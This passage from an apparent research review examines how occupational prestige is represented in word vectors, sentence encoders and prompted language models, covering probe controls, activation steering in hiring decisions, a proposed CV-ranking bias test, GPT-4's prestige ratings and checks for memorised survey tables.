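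Shuffling labels within fields is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes on a language model's reasoning. It shuffles labels only among vectors from the same position in the reasoning, because the probes' success depended partly on position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better on the real labels.

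One check is to shuffle the prestige scores among jobs in the same field, such as restaurants or airlines. If field accounts for 40% of the variance in scores, a fit that learns only the field averages can reach a correlation of about 0.63 on the shuffled scores. A fit to the real scores has to exceed that correlation to show that it orders jobs within fields.

Control tasks test for memorisation, but they can't separate prestige from education or pay, so the partial correlations are still needed. Shuffling the prestige scores also breaks their link with education and pay, so a fit that relies entirely on education would still show high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining AI models, says high selectivity indicates that the vectors encode the target property, which is too strong a claim for prestige.

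### From a direction to a decision

An axis could pass all these checks and still have no effect on what a system does. The closest evidence comes from *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), in which Fuentes and Mueller changed a direction inside three language models and examined the models' answers.

Their direction concerned the user's expertise. They wrote sentences an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and sentences a novice might say, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They computed the direction from the models' internal vectors as a contrast of poles between the two sets. They then gave the models 111 CVs for an IT job, each under four names chosen to suggest the candidate's race and gender, and asked whether to hire the person. While a model processed the question, they added or subtracted a multiple of the direction.

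| Model | Hired, direction strengthened | Hired, no change | Hired, direction weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

Weakening the expertise direction lowered the hiring rate in all three models. Strengthening it had a large effect only in the smallest model, although the hiring rate in Llama-3-8B had little room to rise. In Llama-3-8B, weakening the directions for collaboration and adaptability lowered the hiring rate only to 85.4% and 88.5%, so the large drop for expertise was not just the result of disturbing the model.

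However, although these results show that the direction can change a decision, they don't show that it normally does. The candidates Llama-3-8B rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than the ones it accepted. The candidates the two Gemma models accepted scored only slightly higher than the ones they rejected (35.07 against 34.84 for the smaller model).

Fuentes and Mueller also looked for differences between demographic groups by adding a detail about the user, such as "I'm a woman", to work-related questions. In Gemma-2-2B, the expertise scores were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma-2-9B, they were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. These differences mostly did not show up in the answers. Fuentes and Mueller used the answers' reading level as a sign of the model's estimate of the user's expertise, and it changed with income but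 barely with race or gender.

A model can contain a difference that one measure of its output doesn't detect. But reading level is a narrow measure, and the answers may have differed in other ways. The words "Hispanic" and "Asian" could also shift the vectors for reasons unrelated to expertise. Adding irrelevant details, such as "I'm left-handed", would show how large such shifts usually are.

The hiring task does not show the same pattern. Fuentes and Mueller write in the main text that the internal signals differed by group there too, but their appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in expertise scores or hiring rates.

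### Why the result doesn't transfer to encoders

Expertise is different from prestige. A dishwasher with twenty years' experience is an expert in a low-prestige job. A direction for one could influence hiring decisions while a direction for the other has no effect. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that institutional prestige raised its measure of hiring by 0.16 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.29), which is some evidence that prestige affects hiring decisions. But this is the prestige of institutions, not jobs, and the decisions came from prompted language models.

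In a language model, later layers process the changed vector, so the change can have complicated effects. A sentence encoder's final output is the sentence vector, and what happens next depends on the system that uses it. A simple ranking tool takes the dot product of the vector q for a job advertisement and the vector v for a CV.

Steering adds the same multiple of a prestige axis u to every CV, which changes every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Removing the axis can change the ranking. Suppose that q·u is 0.3, and that two CVs have scores of 0.62 and 0.60 and projections onto u of 0.25 and 0.10. The axis contributes 0.075 to the first score and 0.03 to the second. Without it, the scores are 0.545 and 0.57, so the second CV moves ahead.

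A CV search tool could use a prestige axis without being unfair. A search for a surgeon should rank surgeons above hospital attendants, and the axis might legitimately help it do so. A test for unfairness therefore has to change the prestige of something on the CV that is irrelevant to the job.

### A CV-ranking test

Most of the method comes from *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They used four embedding models to rank CVs by cosine similarity to real job advertisements. When they changed the name on a CV to suggest a different race or gender, a CV in the top five dropped out 45.75% of the time on average.

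That sounds like severe discrimination, but the models were sometimes about as sensitive to harmless changes, such as a few typos or missing line breaks. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also swapped names within the same group, matching them by how often they occur in a large text collection. A prestige test needs similar comparisons:

1. Collect advertisements for several kinds of job, and both suitable and unsuitable CVs for each.
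2. Add one line to every CV about an unrelated summer job many years ago, with no description of the duties.
3. Swap that job for one of higher or lower prestige in the same field, such as waiter (3.6) for table clearer (2.3).
4. As a baseline, make swaps that leave prestige unchanged, such as hardware store salesperson for shoe store salesperson (both 3.3).
5. Record the change in each CV's score and rank, and whether it enters or leaves the shortlist.
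6. Remove the prestige axis from all the vectors and repeat the comparison. Do the same with an education axis and with several hundred random directions.

Everything else on the CV should stay fixed, including the address, because one of Libovický's encoders had a job axis that also tended to order countries by wealth. Using many pairs of summer jobs keeps the result from depending on one unusual title.

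The baseline in step 4 is more useful here than scoring the same CV twice. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) rescores unchanged CVs to allow for instability in its models, but an encoder normally gives the same text almost the same vector every time. An encoder's instability comes from small changes in wording.

The test should also separate the size of the changes from their direction. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, make this distinction in their audit of a CV-ranking encoder, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). Changes in score and shortlisting stayed within their limits, but one measure of ranking stability gave borderline results, one of which involved the neutral baseline. If prestige swaps move CVs a long way but equally often up and down, the tool is unreliable rather than biased towards prestigious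 jobs.

It would be evidence of bias if CVs with the lower-prestige summer job fared worse on average, by more than the baseline swaps can explain. If removing the prestige axis shrinks that gap much more than removing a random direction does, the axis is probably part of the cause. If removing the education axis shrinks the gap just as much, the tool may be responding to the schooling associated with the job. If the gap remains after both removals, something else in the vectors is producing it.

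## What word vectors and prompted language models show

Sociologists began by comparing word vectors with surveys of social standing, and more recent studies ask a chatbot to rate jobs. Some of this work reports correlations with a full scale of jobs, which Libovický's 2023 test of sentence encoders did not.

### An affluence axis in word vectors

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, studied the class associations of everyday words. They paid 398 Americans on the website Mechanical Turk to rate 59 words from 0 (working class) to 100 (upper class). Eleven of the words were jobs, from nanny and plumber to banker and doctor, and the rest included sports, foods and vehicles. The researchers then projected each word's vector onto an axis built from pairs of opposites such as "rich" and "poor".

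The version published in 2019 used 42 of these pairs and three sets of vectors, trained on news, web pages and books. The projections correlated with the ratings at 0.53 to 0.58. Axes built from a single pair did much worse, averaging about 0.2.

The method did worst on jobs. Kozlowski and colleagues took all pairs of words from the same field whose ratings differed significantly, and checked whether the news vectors ordered them as the ratings did. The orders matched for 96% of sports pairs and 94% of vehicle pairs, but only 61% of job pairs. With eleven jobs, 61% probably means 28 pairs out of 46, compared with 23 expected from guessing. One misplaced job can put up to ten pairs in the wrong order, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. In the 2018 preprint, which used eight pairs of opposites, the match for jobs was 53%.

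One likely reason is that the axis measures affluence, while people judge the class of a job by more than money. Another is that the affluence axis leaned slightly towards feminine words in twentieth-century books, and a similar lean could raise nannies and hairdressers relative to engineers. The researchers also built a status axis from pairs such as "prestigious" and "unprestigious", which is closer to occupational prestige. But they used it to trace how ideas of class changed over a century, and their comparison with the survey covers only affluence, gender and race.

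The preprint also reports that the class axis accounted for 0.47% of the variance among all words in the news vectors. A random direction would account for 0.33% on average, because each vector has 300 numbers. The best possible direction accounted for 3.65%. Class therefore accounts for little of the difference between words in general, though it could account for much more of the difference between jobs.

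### Job positions without a chosen axis

In *The presence of occupational structure in online texts*, Kmetty, Koltai and Rudas (2020) started from the idea that a job's standing affects which words appear near it, rather than choosing an axis in advance. In vectors trained on web pages, "senator" had a cosine similarity of 0.21 with "theatre" and 0.05 with "bowling", while "typist" had 0.12 with "theatre" and 0.16 with "bowling".

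They computed the cosine between every two jobs on a list of about 200 one-word titles, then applied factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis that summarises many similarities with a few underlying dimensions. In their preferred version, with three factors, they compared the first factor with the ISEI, the international index based on education and earnings.

| Text behind the vectors | Correlation of first factor with ISEI | Job pairs in the same order |
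|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.71 | 75% |
| Wikipedia, news and other web text | 0.71 | 74% |
| The same text, with vectors that also use parts of words | 0.78 | 77% |

These are good results for a method that uses no ratings and no descriptions of high or low standing. They also hold across different texts, since the first factors from web pages and the Wikipedia collection correlated at 0.97. But the ISEI isn't based on people's opinions of jobs, so the results show a match with socioeconomic position and only indirectly with prestige.

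The researchers used the ISEI as one check when choosing three factors, so the correlation of 0.71 is not entirely independent of the scale. In the web vectors, the first factor's correlation with the ISEI fell as they added a fourth and fifth factor. With two factors, the second correlated more strongly with the ISEI (0.79) than the first did (0.64), so 0.71 is not the highest correlation they found.

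Kmetty and colleagues interpreted each factor by looking at the jobs at its two ends:

| Factor | Interpretation | Jobs at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| First | Institutional power mixed with knowledge | Chairperson, professor, chancellor |
| Second | Knowledge and education | Ecologist, historian, biologist |
| Third | Power and organisation | Secretary, commissioner, treasurer |
| Fourth | Gender | Receptionist, waitress, babysitter |
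| Fifth | Health, or media and culture, depending on the text | Health jobs in one case, novelists and poets in the other |

"Secretary" probably tops the third factor because of titles such as "secretary of state", since a single word vector represents both the office worker and the government minister.

None of the five factors appeared to represent pay, but the vectors may still contain information about it. Well-paid jobs tend to need more education and carry more power, so pay could be spread across the first three factors. Fitting an axis to wages and testing it on other jobs would check this more directly. The result suggests that people write about jobs more in terms of knowledge and authority than wages.

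Doctors, dentists and pharmacists scored much lower on the first factor than on the ISEI. Kmetty and colleagues suggest this is because texts about these jobs often mention illness and because health workers serve people of every class. The explanation is plausible, and it fits the separate health factor in the web vectors. An encoder's prestige axis could also place doctors too low because of their patients, and it would then be mixing a job's subject matter with its standing.

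### The first layer of a large language model

Large language models also start with a fixed vector for each token, which later layers adjust to the context. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* tests the starting vectors of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For the human ratings, 1,750 Americans scored words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. The researchers dropped unsuitable words and scales, leaving 301 words and 28 scales, with an average of 24 ratings per word on each scale.

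The correlation between projections and ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Averaging 24 ratings removes most of their measurement error, which the paper gives as one reason the correlations aren't higher. Even if single ratings had a reliability of only 0.2, the averages would have a reliability of 0.86, and the correlation could still be as high as 0.93. Most of the remaining shortfall must come from the choice of opposites or the vectors themselves.

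The study doesn't test occupational prestige, because its words are not a list of jobs (one of them is "winter"). Its most relevant finding is that the 28 scales overlap. Three dimensions captured 40–55% of the variation in the words' projections onto the scales, and they resemble three that psychologists have found in human ratings since the 1950s: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. A prestige axis would probably overlap with the first two, so it would be harder to show that it measures prestige and not a general impression that some jobs are good or powerful.

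The paper also tests how changing a word's vector affects the model's answers. The researchers asked the model whether it associated a word more with, for example, "kind" or "cruel", then moved the word's vector along a different axis and asked again. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made "kind" a more probable answer. Across the scales, these side effects were larger when the two axes pointed in more similar directions.

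A similar experiment with job titles could test whether moving "plumber" up a prestige axis also makes a model more likely to call plumbers intelligent or honest. If it did, that would show how a difference in prestige could affect other judgments.

### Asking GPT-4 to predict the British survey

Gmyrek and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to rate the job titles from the British survey of prestige and social value from 0 to 100. They told it to answer as a survey respondent representative of the average UK resident. They asked about one title at a time, 50 times each, and averaged the ratings.

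| | Prestige | Social value |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the survey | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4's average score | 54.1 | 63.5 |
| Survey's average score | 45.9 | 48.9 |

GPT-4's scores were too high, by 8 points for prestige and nearly 15 for social value. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the ranking could still be very accurate. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different task, in which language models judged responses about occupational work. The models could agree with workers on the order of the responses but not on the level of the scores. In one family of models, a change in procedure improved the ordering but made the averages for occupations less accurate.

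Agreement on prestige was weakest for clerical jobs, where the correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.92 for professionals. This gap may reflect a narrower range of prestige among clerical jobs rather than worse performance by GPT-4. If the prestige of clerical titles varies only about 40% as much as that of the full list, the narrower range alone would lower a correlation of 0.92 to 0.68.

GPT-4's answers varied much less than people's. For any one job title, the standard deviation of the 50 prestige scores was at most 8.9 points and sometimes zero. Asking 50 times therefore gives a precise estimate of GPT-4's typical answer, but it doesn't show how much British people disagree.

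### GPT-4's errors

To compare scores without the general generosity, Gmyrek and colleagues standardised both sets. GPT-4 then rated 60 of the 580 titles too high by more than half a standard deviation, and 50 too low. Some of the titles they discuss show what kinds of job were involved:

| Title | Survey prestige | GPT-4 prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Charity collector | 31.8 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot conversation trainer | 33.2 | 54.3 |
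| Lifeguard | 57.3 | 45.3 |
| Online scammer | 5.0 | 0 |
| Human trafficker | 2.7 | 0 |

The scores were often too high for digital jobs, such as data miner, and for jobs in marketing and sales. They tended to be too low for illicit and stigmatised work, including organised crime boss and assassin.

The errors on illicit jobs come partly from standardising the scores. GPT-4's score for human traffickers was less than three points below the survey's. But its scores for other jobs were higher on average than the survey's, so traffickers were 54 points below its average, compared with 43 points below the survey's. If both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, this gap alone would be more than half a standard deviation. The errors on charity collectors and lifeguards are more serious because they are also large on the original scale.

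On the 130 core titles, GPT-4's scores were closest to the ratings of White men and women aged 25 and over, and furthest from those of non-White men of all ages and non-White women aged 55 and over. Telling GPT-4 to answer as an older non-White man raised the share of variance explained by only about one percentage point.

Small samples probably explain some of this. About 280 of the people who rated prestige were not White, and dividing them by sex and three age bands leaves fewer than 50 per group on average. Averages from small groups contain more error, so any set of scores would match them less well, regardless of the prompt.

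Gmyrek and colleagues also compared the ratings of older White women and older non-White men. The men rated 19 of the women's top 20 jobs lower than the women did, and all of the women's bottom 20 higher. Some of this would happen by chance, because jobs chosen for being extreme in one group's ratings are usually less extreme in another's. But the men also gave relatively high ratings to manual and service jobs. Only a fifth of the men were born in the UK, and many may have known such jobs from experience.

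### Prestige scales made by prompting

de Vries, Hill and Ruis, in *Developing an occupational prestige scale using Large Language Models*, went a step further and used language models to create new scales. They made four, each for a different aspect of prestige, and compared them with scales based on human ratings. They conclude that prompting commercial models can produce valid measures, with some important limitations.

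Several scales are useful because "prestige" can mean admiration, influence or a good income. If a model's scores for these aspects differ in the same way as people's, it has captured more than a general ranking from good jobs to bad ones. But each of the four scales needs its own human ratings for comparison, because a single prestige survey cannot show whether the scale for one aspect is more accurate than the scale for another.

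A companion paper, *What do Large Language Models ‘think’ determines occupational prestige?*, asked GPT-4o to rate the social status of common jobs and justify the ratings. The justifications included several causes of prestige that sociologists had already identified.

Such justifications are weak evidence about how a model arrives at its scores. In the British study, GPT-4 had to write the score first and the reasons below it. Language models produce text in order, so the reasons cannot have influenced the score. They may still be a good summary of what people write about a job. For lifeguards, GPT-4 wrote that the job needs no advanced degree and is often done by students. These facts might explain a low score, but the only way to find out is to vary them and see whether the score changes.

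### Matching averages, different structure

A model can match the average answer to every question in a survey and still answer unlike any group of people. Suppose that people and a model both rate nurses and bankers:

| | Nurse | Banker |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the people | 80 | 40 |
| Second half of the people | 40 | 80 |
| First half of the model's runs | 70 | 70 |
| Second half of the model's runs | 50 | 50 |

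Nurses and bankers both get an average rating of 60, from people and from the model. But people who rate nurses highly rate bankers low, while model runs that rate nurses highly also rate bankers highly.

Libovický (2026) developed a measure of this difference in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. The test used four small open models and 143 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion and family. Libovický correlated the answers to every pair of questions, first across people and then across runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations.

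A model by the French company Mistral had the closest match on average answers when it wrote out its reasoning before each answer. Its average squared difference from Americans was 0.022, within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 found between Western countries. But its distance on the new measure was 1.62, far above the range of 0.64 to 0.95 between the countries compared. Its answers were too closely tied to one another, as if each run followed a rigid set of principles.

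Part of that gap may be noise, because correlations from a limited number of model runs are less precise than those from over a thousand people. But the size of the gap and the unusually strong correlations suggest that most of the gap is real.

A model with the wrong structure can still rank jobs correctly by prestige, because the ranking uses only each job's average score. The structure matters to anyone who wants to use model runs in place of survey respondents, for example to study which groups disagree about nurses. Gmyrek and colleagues sent each title to GPT-4 in a separate request, so their 50 runs cannot be used this way. The tenth score for "nurse" is no more related to the tenth score for "banker" than to any other score for "banker".

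Libovický's results also depended heavily on the settings. When the same Mistral model always chose the most probable next word, instead of sampling from the likely ones, its squared difference from Americans rose from 0.022 to 0.188. By comparison, the two countries that differed most, Germany and Iran, had a difference of 0.069. A prestige study that uses one prompt and one setting could therefore overstate or understate what a model can do.

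### Could the models have memorised prestige tables?

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include published prestige scores. Gmyrek and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have drawn on earlier studies, and OpenAI has not said exactly what the model was trained on.

GPT-4 was probably not trained on the British scores. Its answers date from 2023, and the article presenting the scores from the March 2022 survey came out in 2024. But tables from older surveys have been online for many years, and prestige rankings are broadly similar across countries, so a model that had memorised the American ratings would match the British scores fairly well.

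GPT-4's scores for social value are some evidence against memorisation. They correlated with people's at 0.89, almost as high as for prestige, even though research on the social value of jobs is new and has produced few tables to memorise. However, prestige and social value overlap, so memorised prestige scores would help GPT-4 estimate both.

However, GPT-4 scored digital jobs such as chatbot trainer and data miner far too high. These jobs are missing from older surveys, so the errors would be expected if tables from those surveys helped GPT-4 score the other jobs. The errors could also occur because there was less text about new jobs, or because the people surveyed didn't know what a data miner does.

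Better tests are possible, and most of them look for traces of a particular survey's errors:

- **Near-duplicate titles.** American raters put funeral home directors well above funeral directors, probably in part by chance. A model that had not seen the table would have little reason to reproduce that gap. One pair proves nothing, but a model that reproduced such gaps across dozens of pairs would probably have memorised them.
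- **A second survey.** Scores based on general knowledge should match two equally reliable surveys of the same public about equally well. Memorised scores should match the published one noticeably better.
- **The noise ceiling.** A model that has not seen a survey's errors should not correlate with it above the noise ceiling, except by a little luck. Memorisation would be easiest to detect in the middle of the scale, where the ceiling is lower.
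- **Invented jobs.** No table contains a title that a researcher made up yesterday. Comparing a model's scores for such titles with people's would show how much both depend on the sound of the words.

Memorised prestige tables are much less likely to explain the results with word vectors. The web vectors were trained on 600 billion tokens of text, and "doctor" was their 1,496th most common word. By the usual rule of thumb for word frequencies, it occurred tens of millions of times. A thousand copies of a prestige table would account for less than 0.01% of those occurrences, too few to change the word's vector much.

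Sentence encoders are harder to judge, because many recent ones started as large language models that may have memorised tables of prestige scores. Encoding a neutral sentence like "They work as a plumber" involves no request for a prestige score, so a memorised score would have to affect the vector without one. If it did, cross-validating a supervised fit would not solve the problem, because the held-out jobs' ratings would still have been in the encoder's training text.

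Where a model learned its prestige ranking matters more for some purposes than others. A model that repeats a survey from 2012 doesn't help someone measure current attitudes. An auditor can mostly ignore the source, because a hiring tool that favours prestigious jobs does the same harm whether it learned the ranking from a survey table or from novels.

### What each method measures

A projection and a prompted score measure different things. The projection is a property of the vector, and researchers can compute it without asking the model about prestige. The prompted score is a prediction of what people would say, in response to a question that names prestige and often the country. It also depends on how the developer trained the model to answer. Training that rewards positive and inoffensive replies could make a model less likely to give a legal job a very low score, which might partly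 explain GPT-4's generous ratings.

A model's projections can also disagree with its answers, as Fuentes and Mueller found with their expertise direction. The expertise score was nearly always higher when a question came with a statement that the user worked in the relevant profession than when the user had an unrelated job. So the direction tracked relevant information, even though the answers to the same questions showed few of the differences between groups.

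An auditor should therefore test the model the system uses. A chatbot's ratings are irrelevant to a search tool that compares vectors, even if the same company made the chatbot and the encoder.

Prompting is practical for measuring attitudes because it needs no axis, can handle titles of any length, and lets the researcher specify a country in the question. Its main disadvantage is that the result depends on instructions, which a researcher can keep adjusting until the scores match the survey. With word vectors, unlike the two newer methods, researchers can train a model with little computation on text from a single decade, as Kozlowski and colleagues did for each decade of the twentieth century. They can therefore study periods when no one ran a prestige survey.

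### Why the correlations can't be ranked

It is tempting to line up the published results and conclude that prompting works best:

| Study | What it ranked | Human scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski and colleagues | 59 words, 11 of them jobs | Class ratings | Correlation 0.53–0.58 |
| Kmetty and colleagues | About 200 one-word job titles | ISEI | Correlation 0.71–0.78 |
| *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* | 301 general words | 28 scales of meaning | Correlation 0.3–0.7 |
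| Libovický's 2023 test | 60 jobs from the two ends of a survey | Two prestige groups | Accuracy 85–93% |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | 580 titles, including illicit work | Prestige ratings | Correlation 0.92 |

The lists of jobs differ too much to compare these results directly. The British list runs from human traffickers to cardiologists, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. With the same correction as before, GPT-4's 0.92 would fall to 0.76 on a list with half the spread, about the same as the word vectors' results.

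The highest correlation to expect also depends on the scale. Judging by the American overlap between prestige and socioeconomic position, word vectors that reproduced people's prestige ratings perfectly might correlate at only about 0.84 with an index like the ISEI. A correlation of 0.78 is very high relative to that limit.

The encoder result can't be placed on this list at all, because accuracy on two extreme groups reveals so little about the full ranking.

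A fair comparison would use the same titles, survey and statistic for every method, and as far as possible the same model. Using the same model has become easier because many new encoders are adapted from language models that are also available as chatbots. With such a pair, a researcher could rank the British titles by the chatbot's first-layer vectors, by the encoder's sentence embeddings and by the chatbot's answers. The first-layer method would have to average the vectors for titles of several tokens, so one-word titles are worth reporting separately. The anchor sentences for the two axes should use the same definition of prestige as the prompt.

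If the answers matched the survey much better than the embeddings did, the model would have information about prestige that the proposed axis misses. A supervised fit could show whether the embeddings contain that information in some other direction. If the two matched the survey about equally well, the next check would be whether they made the same errors, such as placing lifeguards too low and data miners too high.

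The prompting part of this comparison is also the simplest way to update the British results, since GPT-4 is now several generations old. Repeating the prestige questions takes 29,000 short requests (580 titles, 50 times each), but a first look with five answers per title would need only 2,900.
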